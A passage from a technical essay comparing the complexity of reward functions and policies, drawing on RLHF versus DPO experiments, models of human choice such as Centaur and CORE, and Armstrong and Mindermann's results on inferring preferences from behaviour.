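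The earlier paper *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) proves a result without relying on any unproved assumption. In its example, the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two bits of the agent's choice, and the reward is 1 when every bit is 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the agent can reach the reward exactly when that number is even. Computing the value function therefore requires determining whether the number of 1s is even, which a 1984 theorem shows AC0 circuits can't do.

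The gap is certain but small. A loop of a few lines can check almost instantly whether the number of 1s is even. If we measured program length with any reasonable time limit, the value function would be about as simple as the reward function. Zhu and colleagues extend their result to a broader family of environments, but Feng and Zhong point out that a network with a fixed number of layers can compute the value functions in those environments too.

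Both papers also include experiments on simulated robots. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments, then trained small neural networks to reproduce the reward function, the robot's dynamics and the learned Q-function. The networks made much larger errors on the Q-function than on the other two. Feng and Zhong added the policy to the comparison and used four environments, with networks and datasets of several sizes. The errors were always largest for the Q-function, second largest for the policy, and smaller for the reward function and dynamics.

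These experiments support the order for tasks of this type, but their reward functions were bound to be simple because people wrote them by hand as short formulas, for example to reward a robot for moving forward and penalise it for using too much force. We can't infer from these experiments whether a reward function that captured human values would also be easier to represent than the behaviour it rewards.

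## Comparing reward models with policies in language-model training

Language-model training is a better test than those robot experiments, because the reward comes from human judgments and nobody has a formula for it. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. To improve it, developers show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They can use these comparisons in two ways.

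The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Developers first train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer. They then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. The reward model r has to predict the comparisons by the Bradley-Terry formula:

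chance that a person prefers y to z = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

Equal rewards predict an even split, and a difference of 1.39 predicts that 80% of people will choose y.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the policy π that best balances reward against the penalty. For a given prompt:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

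Here π_ref is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives the reward that a policy implies:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. We can therefore predict people's choices from the policy alone, and adjust the policy until the predictions fit the data.

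Suppose a prompt has ten possible responses, the reference model gives each a 10% chance, and β is 1. If the trained policy gives response A 40% and response B 10%, the implied reward of A is higher by log 4, or 1.39, so the policy predicts that 80% of people prefer A to B. If the reference model had already given A 40% and B 10%, the same policy would predict an even split.

A policy of the form above keeps information about less-preferred responses in its probabilities, whereas always ordering the same favourite dish reveals nothing about how the diner ranks the others. Given the reference model and β, the reward determines the policy, and the policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. With unlimited computing time, their Kolmogorov complexities are therefore equal up to a constant.

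### When the two routes agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both routes lead to the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the available reward models are exactly the rewards that the available policies imply. Training must also find the exact best fit, and the available policies must include the one that DPO would choose from all possible policies.

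RLHF and DPO fit the same comparisons with the same set of functions, so they find the same reward. The second stage of RLHF then searches for the best policy for that reward, which DPO has already found. This holds for any number of comparisons.

A reward model contains no more information about the raters than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling new responses from the language model doesn't produce any new human judgments. So if RLHF works better in practice, it must be because one of the idealised conditions doesn't hold.

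Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the agreement between DPO and RLHF also depends on the quality of the reference model. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model makes B 100 times as likely as A. With β = 1, the best policy still makes B 25 times as likely. This is a problem for anyone who wants A, but with unlimited data it affects both methods equally, because the formula gives the same policy for each. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's training signal fades as the policy improves, which would be a failure of optimisation. In the example, the policy's implied reward ranks A first even though the policy usually produces B, so the implied reward is the better measure of people's preferences.

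### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the theorem on a task that came close to its conditions. They used open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The task was to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training data included 92,900 human comparisons of summaries. For each size, the reward model and the DPO policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model differed only in having one extra layer that output a number.

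The second stage of the reward-model route used DPO instead of ordinary reinforcement learning, to keep the optimiser the same too. The language model generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o then judged the results on 600 posts, and Swamy and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds.

The reward-model route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, although the two routes should have performed equally well. The gap stayed about the same when both routes had only a fraction of the comparisons. With 600 posts, chance moves a win rate by about two points, so a gap this large is unlikely to be noise.

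Swamy and colleagues then checked several other explanations:

- A second pass of DPO over the data didn't close the gap, so the cause wasn't simply more training.
- The reward-model route also did better on a score based on the comparisons and the penalty, without GPT-4o as judge.
- Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier.
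- The reward model could still improve a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, so the advantage didn't depend on varied data.

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. This is a version of Ng and Russell's claim that rewards are more succinct than policies. They also assume that neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. On this account, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward, and the second stage has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

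In one maze example, a preference for routes that reach the exit is enough to learn the reward, but learning the policy directly requires examples for every junction.

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues provides some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A policy wrote several summaries, and a reward model selected the best. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones gave no clear improvement. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't need the capacity of the larger networks, but it doesn't show that writing them does, because the experiment varied the size of the reward model and not how hard the policy was to learn.

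### Two tasks without the gap

If the advantage exists because the reward is simpler than the policy, it should disappear on tasks where the two are about equally complex. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on two such tasks.

The first was to summarise each post in two words. A policy that writes a long summary has to choose each word with the rest of the summary in mind. A two-word summary needs little planning, and turning a reward into a policy takes little more than comparing the options, so the policy is simpler. The reward model now improved the DPO policy by about one point at most, which is within the noise.

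The second task used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in order, in the new summary. Computing this score requires the reference text, and copying that text gives a perfect score. A program that scores summaries of all 92,900 training posts would have to store up to 92,900 texts of 53 tokens, which is nearly 80 million bits before compression at about 16 bits per token. A program that writes the summaries needs the same texts. The reward model gave no improvement on this task.

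These are good tests, because Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicted both results and most competing explanations did not. But the results aren't directly comparable with the gap of 10 to 12 points. They show whether a reward model could improve a policy already trained with DPO, whereas the larger gap is between DPO and a reward-model route that started from the original checkpoint. On ordinary summaries, the reward model did improve the DPO policy. A null result could also have other causes. Two-word summaries leave less room for one policy to be better than another, and their labels came from GPT-4o instead of people. In the ROUGE-L task, a reward model isn't given the reference text for a new post, so it may have learned very little. However, the DPO policy hadn't reached its limit, since a second pass of DPO raised its score slightly.

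### Why an exact mapping can be easier in one direction

One object can be easier to learn than another even when each determines the other exactly, because converting between them can take very different amounts of work depending on the direction.

We can compute a policy's implied reward for a summary by running the policy and the reference model once each on that summary and taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Computing the policy from a reward requires Z, a sum over every possible summary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^249 summaries of 53 tokens. Training methods avoid this sum by approximating the policy, but they still have to search.

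A language model also writes one token at a time, so generating good text requires estimating how good each next token is, given everything that could follow. This estimate is a version of the Q-function, which was the hardest object to fit in the robot experiments. Swamy and colleagues point out that DPO effectively learns this function, even though we can write its result as a reward. So using DPO doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning a policy.

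### Rival explanations

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this account. They prove that a DPO policy can learn to recognise good responses without learning to generate them. The supposed need to learn both was one proposed explanation for why the rewards implied by DPO policies predict human choices less accurately than ordinary reward models do. Earlier work had found this gap, and Swamy and colleagues saw it in their own models.

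Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem. A policy that makes each correct answer 1,000 times as likely, and barely changes the probability of each wrong answer, implies a clearly higher reward for correct answers. That reward can be used to identify correct answers reliably, yet the policy still solves the problem only once in a billion attempts.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but may be very hard to find. The implied reward of a DPO policy told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. However, the same policy generated no correct routes.

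Razin and colleagues blame the lower accuracy on wording instead. They trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the responses. The ordinary reward models were still right every time, while the implied rewards were right about 2% of the time. In a more realistic test, they trained both on general chat data:

| Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implied reward |
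|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The last row complicates any simple claim that reward models are easier to learn, because the implied reward generalised better when the subject changed.

Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may still explain why policies trained by the two routes differ in quality. Their result therefore weakens the evidence from prediction accuracy more than the evidence from win rates. It also shows that a policy's complexity depends on how hard we optimise it. A policy that only gives correct answers somewhat more probability than incorrect ones can be easy to represent, even when a policy that reliably produces correct answers is not.

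The policy class may also be too limited. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the closest fit to the true reward among those its policies can imply, and that even the closest fit can be bad. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. The average reward ends up lower than before training, even with unlimited and accurate data. This failure comes from a mismatch between the policy class and the reward, even though the reward is simple enough to write down as three numbers.

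Other work suggests that the data matter. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. If people have only compared A with B, and always preferred A, DPO can fit the data by moving probability from B to an answer nobody has judged. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that sampling from the current policy improves coverage with each update, which makes the next update more accurate. Swamy and colleagues sampled only once, from the starting model, so this effect, which builds up over many rounds, can explain little of their gap. It may explain more of the advantage in other experiments.

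The generation-verification gap may not be fixed for a given task. In experiments with made-up facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites work in which models were better at generating than at verifying.

### How many comparisons each route needs

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a case in which a reward is provably easier to learn than a policy. The model writes two tokens, and d features describe the first one. Only k of those features affect its reward. Learning the reward requires finding those k features and their weights. Learning a policy with DPO also requires accounting for how good the second token is likely to be after each choice of the first. That expected quality depends on the reference model and can involve all d features.

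With n comparisons, the error in the reward is of order

- d/n for DPO
- (k log d)/n for the reward model

If d = 1,000 and k = 10, then k log d is about 69. If we ignore constants, DPO therefore needs over 14 times as many comparisons as the reward model. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes 100,000 comparisons with DPO and about 6,900 with the reward model.

These figures resemble the counting bound. Choosing 10 features out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, and giving each an 8-bit weight takes another 80, or 158 in total. A full list of 1,000 weights takes 8,000 bits. But the policy's Kolmogorov complexity is far below 8,000 bits if we supply the reference model and the features, because a short program can compute the policy from the 158-bit reward. DPO needs more data because it estimates the 1,000 weights without using the short rule that determines them.

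The advantage also depends on how we fit the reward. The (k log d)/n rate requires a method that can find the best set of 10 features from about 10^23 possible sets. For a method that runs in reasonable time, Shi and colleagues prove only the square root of that rate. To guarantee an error of 0.01, this method would need about 690,000 comparisons, more than DPO needs, though it may do better in practice. The proof that DPO can't beat d/n applies only when n is at least of order d², which here is a million comparisons.

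Real rewards may also be less sparse than this. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that an effective reward model can use 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the advantage from a factor of 14 to a factor of 2 to 3.5. Razin and colleagues add that the construction uses non-standard reward models and a fitting method tailored to the particular reward. Still, in small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, Shi and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did better than implied rewards when comparisons were scarce.

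With unlimited data, the better route depends on what each network can represent:

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy network can represent the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both routes find the best policy |
| Yes | No | The reward-model route is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win, but they tie if the two classes match |

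DPO performs better in the third row because errors in a poor reward model carry over to the policy, whereas DPO can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Shi and colleagues produced this case by training only the last part of a reward model. A 2026 statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, similarly concludes that the better method depends on how expressive the models are, how much data is available and how well the assumptions fit.

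### Learnability as a measure of complexity

One could take these results as modest evidence that human values are simpler than human behaviour. For summaries of ordinary length, a network learned to judge quality more easily than it learned to produce it, and this advantage disappeared in two cases where, in theory, it should. But ease of learning is different from description length, as we can see by bounding the description length in the same experiments.

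Suppose we already have the starting checkpoint, the 92,900 pairs of summaries and the training code with its random seed. To reproduce the reward model, we only need to know which summary people preferred in each pair and rerun the training. Those preferences take one bit per pair, or 92,900 bits in total, about 12 kilobytes. The same bits are enough to reproduce the DPO policy and the policy that the reward model helped to train. Given the same starting materials, all three networks therefore have the same upper bound on their complexity, although the policy trained with the reward model beats the DPO policy by ten points or more.

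This bounds the description length of particular trained networks, which match the raters imperfectly, rather than the complexity of the raters' values. It also takes as given a language model that already contains a great deal of information about what people write and like. Including that model would make the description far longer, since even the smallest Pythia model used here takes about 22 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. The model's actual complexity could be much lower, but nobody knows by how much.

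The ranking of objects may also depend on the learner. A network with a different architecture might learn other functions easily. The results on paraphrases suggest this, because two versions of the same network that differed only in how they computed the reward generalised very differently. Judging forum summaries also involves only a small part of what people care about. For example, it never requires weighing a friendship against a career.

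Finally, the comparisons record what raters chose, including their mistakes. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for random mistakes, because it gives the worse response some chance of being chosen, but it doesn't correct for a consistent bias. If raters tend to pick the longer summary without thinking it better, a reward model that fits their choices well will reward length, and the bits that describe this habit will count as part of the reward. Combining raters causes another problem, which Swamy and colleagues acknowledge. If one rater ranks three summaries A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward function fits these majority preferences, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

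## Measuring human behaviour with its errors included

A reward model that favours long summaries has learned a habit of its raters. A policy should include such habits. The simplest policy is a choice function, which in the ten-outcome world gives a person's choice from each of the 1,013 menus with at least two outcomes. Recording her choice from a menu of k outcomes takes log2 k bits, because she can choose any of them.

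| Menu size | Number of menus | Bits per menu | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 1.00 | 45.0 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.58 | 190.2 |
| 4 | 210 | 2.00 | 420.0 |
| 5 | 252 | 2.32 | 585.1 |
| 6 | 210 | 2.58 | 542.8 |
| 7 | 120 | 2.81 | 336.9 |
| 8 | 45 | 3.00 | 135.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 3.17 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.32 | 3.3 |
| All | 1,013 | | 2,290 |

If all her choices follow one strict ranking, 21.8 bits are enough, which is less than 1% of 2,290. Her choices follow such a ranking if and only if removing unchosen options from a menu never changes what she takes. Someone who takes C from a menu of A, B and C, but takes A when B is removed, fails this test.

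The total also depends on what counts as a different situation. The person who takes B instead of A whenever the menu lists B first responds to the order of the options, so we have to treat each order as a separate menu. There are 9,864,090 ordered menus, and a table of choices from all of them takes about 31 million bits. Her policy is hardly longer than before. It consists of her ranking, the names of the two outcomes (5.5 bits) and a short rule about which comes first.

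### A ranking and its exceptions

For example, we can describe her policy in two parts, a ranking and the cases where her choices depart from it.

Suppose first that the errors have nothing in common. Identifying one of the 1,013 menus takes about 10 bits. Identifying the wrong option chosen takes 0 bits on a menu of two, which has only one wrong option, and up to 3.2 bits on the menu of ten. The average across menus is 1.9 bits, so each error takes about 12 bits to describe. Ten errors add 120 bits to the 21.8 for the ranking. At about 190 errors, the list of errors is as long as the full table, so using the ranking no longer saves anything.

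Now suppose that she always takes the second-best option. All 1,013 of her choices depart from the ranking, but a single rule describes them. Picking the rule from an agreed list of eight takes 3 bits, which brings the total to about 25. Her description is therefore shorter than that of someone who makes two unrelated mistakes in her life, which takes about 46 bits. The rule would take more than 3 bits in an ordinary programming language, but the description would still include it only once.

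A bias can also apply to only some menus. If she takes the second best only when there are seven or more options, specifying the threshold takes about 3 more bits. The rule covers 176 menus, and listing her choices from them separately would take over 2,200 bits. The length of a policy therefore depends much more on how regular the errors are than on how many there are.

Some people's choices might fit two rankings better than one ranking with exceptions. For instance, someone might use one ranking when hungry and another after lunch. Two rankings take 43.6 bits, and specifying which one applies to each menu takes another 1,013 bits if there is no rule for it.

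It can be hard to find the shortest description of this type. *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) cites proofs by Apesteguia and Ballester and by Demuynck that explaining choices with the smallest number of rankings is NP-complete. A short rule may therefore exist behind someone's errors even if we fail to find it. Some biases are easier to detect. Demuynck also proved that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether choices fit a standard model of status-quo bias.

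### Random noise

So far, she has always made the same choice from the same menu, but real people often don't. Suppose she takes her top-ranked option 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the others at random. Her policy now gives each option a probability, but describing it still takes only the ranking, 8 bits for the error rate and a line of code.

A record of what she actually did is much longer. Recording an event to which a rule gives probability p takes −log2 p bits. Taking her favourite adds only 0.07 bits to the record, but a slip on a menu of five adds 6.3 bits. One pass through all 1,013 menus contains about 51 slips and takes about 386 bits to record. A second pass adds about 386 more because the slips fall in different places, while the rule stays the same length.

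If we measure the complexity of human behaviour from a record of what people do, the estimate can be as large as we like, since we can always watch for longer. For predicting or imitating people, the relevant thing to measure is the rule that produces their behaviour.

The same formula connects description length to experiments on prediction. Researchers usually score a model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log p with natural logarithms, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A model with a lower score lets us record the same choices in fewer bits, though we also have to count the bits that describe the model.

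### Risky choices

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues tested how much structure human choices have beyond a utility curve. They collected choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many problems as in the largest earlier dataset. Then they trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the last.

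The most restricted network could learn any utility curve for money, but had to combine utilities with probabilities as expected utility theory does. The next could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network could use all the information about both gambles in any way. Accuracy is the share of problems in which a model predicted the option that most people chose.

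| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories to try to match the accuracy of the unrestricted network with a more compact model. It has two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and blends them according to which gambles are on offer. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model uses a fixed probability instead.

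A utility curve already accounts for most of what the best network can predict. The remaining improvement comes mainly from modelling how the value people put on a gamble depends on the alternative, which no single ranking of gambles can represent.

We can roughly check whether the extra structure is worth its length. Recording the majority's choice in every problem takes 9,831 bits without a model. With the expected-utility model, we record only where it is wrong, which takes about 6,810 bits. With the mixture, this takes about 6,200 bits. To make the whole description shorter, the mixture's extra parts would therefore have to fit into about 610 bits, or 38 numbers at 16 bits each. The two neural networks that do the blending almost certainly contain more numbers than that.

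This test underrates the mixture because it ignores the size of each majority. Recording the exact proportions would take more bits, and a better model could save more of them. The result also depends on the amount of data. With datasets as small as earlier ones, theories devised by people tended to predict better than the networks. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a lack of data may have kept psychological theories simple. If so, the simplicity of existing theories is weak evidence that human choice is simple.

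### Tiny networks for individual subjects

A model of what most people choose can miss an individual's habits. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted a separate recurrent network to each subject. They used six tasks in which animals or people repeatedly choose between options and have to learn which ones currently give the most reward. Each network carries a few numbers, called units, from one trial to the next and updates them after each outcome.

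Ji-An and colleagues found that networks with one to four units predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than any of the more than 30 classical models they tried. Larger networks did no better. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a classical model. The researchers describe the gains as robust, but in some cases "numerically modest".

The human data covered 3,889 people who each completed only 150 to 200 trials, whereas in the animal data a network needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to beat the classical models. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, then trained a small network for each person to copy the teacher's predictions about that person. Networks with 5 to 20 units did best, and even those with 2 to 4 units beat classical models that tracked the same number of variables.

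Some of the structure that Ji-An and colleagues found has a very short description. In one monkey, the value of an option that had just gone unrewarded drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in classical models. When they added this rule, a single line of code, to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network, whose dozens of parameters had mostly encoded the same rule.

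The number of units measures how many numbers a subject has to carry from one trial to the next, but the formula for updating even a single number could be very long.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, took the opposite approach and fitted one large model to many tasks. Their model, Centaur, starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. They kept Llama's own parameters fixed and trained only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

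Centaur's average score on people whose data was held out of training was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.56 for the classical models and 0.58 for the original Llama (lower is better). Its gain over the classical models is a little under a fifth of a bit per response. Centaur beat the classical models in all but one of the experiments that had one for comparison.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, doubted that the model follows the tasks at all. They tested it on four tasks on which it does especially well. It still predicted better than the classical models when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". When they left only the sequence of past choices, it still predicted better on two of the four tasks.

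Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments, using smaller models trained on the same data. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When placeholders such as "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and what they won, the models did worse than guessing, and with only past choices they did worse still. So past choices alone predict behaviour well in a few tasks but not in most. Liu and Ding's result about instructions seems to hold more broadly, perhaps because the description of each trial contains most of the same information as the instructions.

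In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) raise the objection that matters most for description length. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a whole sequence of choices. Suppose that one of two slot machines pays better for 50 trials, and then the other does. A model that repeats the person's last choice will be right on most trials, because people rarely switch. When the model plays by itself, it repeats its own last choice, so it never changes machines.

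Centaur had a milder version of this problem. When it played by itself, it adapted only weakly after the machines changed, and in some runs it never switched. People explore more when they have more trials left, and Centaur failed to reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had run the same exploration task and reported that Centaur's rewards and exploration were similar to people's. The two teams measured different things, so both results could be right, but together they give only limited support for using Centaur as a stand-in for a person.

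When we score a model on its predictions, we give it the person's earlier choices as input and, as with conditional complexity, don't count them towards the total. Part of the description of her behaviour is then in the input rather than the model. To measure a policy, we need a model that can also produce the behaviour without being given her earlier choices.

Other critics object that Centaur doesn't explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and that the same method could fit data that has nothing to do with people. This is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but it is less serious here because a policy only describes behaviour.

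### Why parameter counts are loose upper bounds

Llama's 70 billion parameters take 280 billion bits at the four-bit precision that Centaur uses. The added parameters, about 105 million at 16 bits each, take another 1.7 billion. The total is a very loose upper bound on Centaur's complexity.

One reason is that the training data limit how much information the added parameters can contain. As with the reward models for summaries, we can recreate these parameters by rerunning the training. Given Llama and the other training materials, we only need to supply the roughly 9.7 million choices in the training set. If Llama predicts them as well as it predicted the test set, they take about 8 million bits, about a 200th of the 1.7 billion bits used to store the parameters.

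Another reason is that much smaller models can perform as well. Oh and Gobet trained 14 models ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. With enough added parameters, a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur on new people in familiar experiments.

*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a model with 452,608 parameters that is not built on a language model. It consists of six layers of memory. Each layer stores the difference between what it predicted and what came next, and old memories fade at a rate that depends on context. Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments. On held-out sessions, its prediction loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. This comparison gives CORE an advantage because it had trained on all of these studies, while Centaur had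 trained on only part of the wider collection they come from. CORE also beat a standard network of similar design, trained on the same data, in all 62 studies.

We can also estimate a two-part description directly from Binz and Schulz's figures. With the fitted parameters, recording the training choices takes 3,066,566 nats, or 4.42 million bits. They also report the marginal likelihood, which averages the probability of the data over all possible parameter values instead of using the best ones. This gives 3,498,133 nats, or 5.05 million bits, a total that includes the information needed to specify the parameters, but only to the precision that the data justify. The difference is about 620,000 bits, or 1.4 bits per parameter. Storing the same parameters at 16 bits each would take 7.2 million bits.

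A variant of CORE shows the trade-off between the two parts. It read the experiments in word fragments instead of speech sounds and had many more parameters. It fitted the training choices better, saving about 234,000 bits, but its parameters added about 394,000, so the total was longer. The variant also predicted new sessions less well.

These figures come from an approximation to the marginal likelihood and a single training run, and they don't count the text of the experiments or the model's code. Still, 620,000 bits is under 80 kilobytes, which is very little for a rule that predicts choices in 137 experiments. The rule leaves out a great deal of human behaviour, though. When CORE simulated participants, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies. It did worst on language and social judgment, probably because many of those tasks need knowledge from outside the laboratory.

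Nobody knows how close any of these models is to the shortest possible one. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* argues that it is sometimes computationally intractable to convert a predictive model into an equally accurate interpretable one. But it isn't always hard. In one of the Psych-101 experiments, people chose between two products rated by four experts. Binz and colleagues found that a weighted average of two simple rules, "count the positive ratings" and "trust the best expert", fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

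### What a policy contains besides values

If we split a policy into a planner and a reward function, the planner has to account for everything that comes between what a person wants and what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention false beliefs, forgetfulness, limited planning and biases such as loss aversion.

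A false belief can change a policy without making it look irrational. Suppose someone wants as few people as possible to go hungry, but has mixed up outcomes A and J. She takes J whenever she can and avoids A. Her choices follow a strict ranking and pass every test of consistency, but she would rank the outcomes differently if she knew the facts. Describing her mistake takes 5.5 bits, the amount needed to specify which two outcomes she swapped.

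A policy also includes the limits of a person's memory. When Binz and Schulz removed forgetting from CORE, the total description of the choices grew by about 190,000 bits, evidently because people's choices depend on what they have forgotten and a model that remembers everything has to account for this less directly. Centaur may lack some of these limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from a person's.

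A policy also includes habits and skills, and a skill such as chess can take up far more space than any of these errors.

Much of this varies from person to person, and current models capture little of the variation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave language models details such as a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. The details made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant's choices. The models or the details may be at fault, but the result means the figures for Centaur and CORE mostly describe what people have in common.

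A policy can also leave out some of a person's values. Suppose that A is her favourite outcome and that every menu she ever meets includes it. She chooses A from all 511 such menus, so her behaviour contains only the 3.3 bits needed to identify A. Her ranking of the other nine outcomes would take another 18.5 bits, but none of her choices depend on it. A policy defined for all 1,013 menus would include that ranking, but only as claims about what she would choose from menus she never meets.

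Models trained on behaviour have the same gap. Oh and Gobet's eight main models had nearly equal scores on familiar experiments, between 0.51 and 0.54 nats, but their scores on 18 new experiments ranged from 0.79 to 1.03. Models that make similar predictions about situations people have already faced can make very different ones about other situations. Some values may never affect a choice in any situation, such as a person's hope that strangers will be happy long after her death, if nothing she can do would make a difference to them.

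## Separating values from errors in a policy

Suppose we know a person's complete policy, so we can predict what she would choose from any menu, including menus she will never face. We still have to work out which of her choices reflect her values and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved several results about this task, describe a person by a pair (p, R), where p is her planner and R her reward function. The pair is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in their setting already knows π and the environment perfectly, so the difficulty isn't a shortage of data.

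In the ten-outcome world, each menu is a state and taking an option is an action. A ranking of the outcomes can stand in for R, and reversing the ranking is like changing the sign of every reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof uses a planner that returns the given policy π whatever reward function it receives. So even if someone always chooses A when it is available, her behaviour is compatible with her hating A more than anything else.

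An AI can't get around this by acting cautiously either. Its regret is the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have got. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. For example, suppose the AI must choose A or B for someone, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The largest possible regret is 2. If the AI tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

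We therefore need some assumption about the planner, and simplicity is an obvious candidate. Describing an arbitrary planner requires a choice function for each of the 3,628,800 rankings, which takes about 8.3 billion bits. Few planners have short descriptions, so we might hope that the shortest compatible pair of planner and ranking is the right one.

### Three short pairs and a reversal

Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd pairs are always among the shortest.

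| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and returns π | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what π does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what π does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is a mistake |

To prove that the first pair is short, let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π.

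1. A program can generate p and R and then apply p to R, which gives π. So K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a, where a is the length of the code that applies one to the other.
2. A program can generate π, wrap it in a planner that returns π whatever the reward, and attach a reward of zero. So K(first pair) ≤ K(π) + b, where b is the length of the wrapper.

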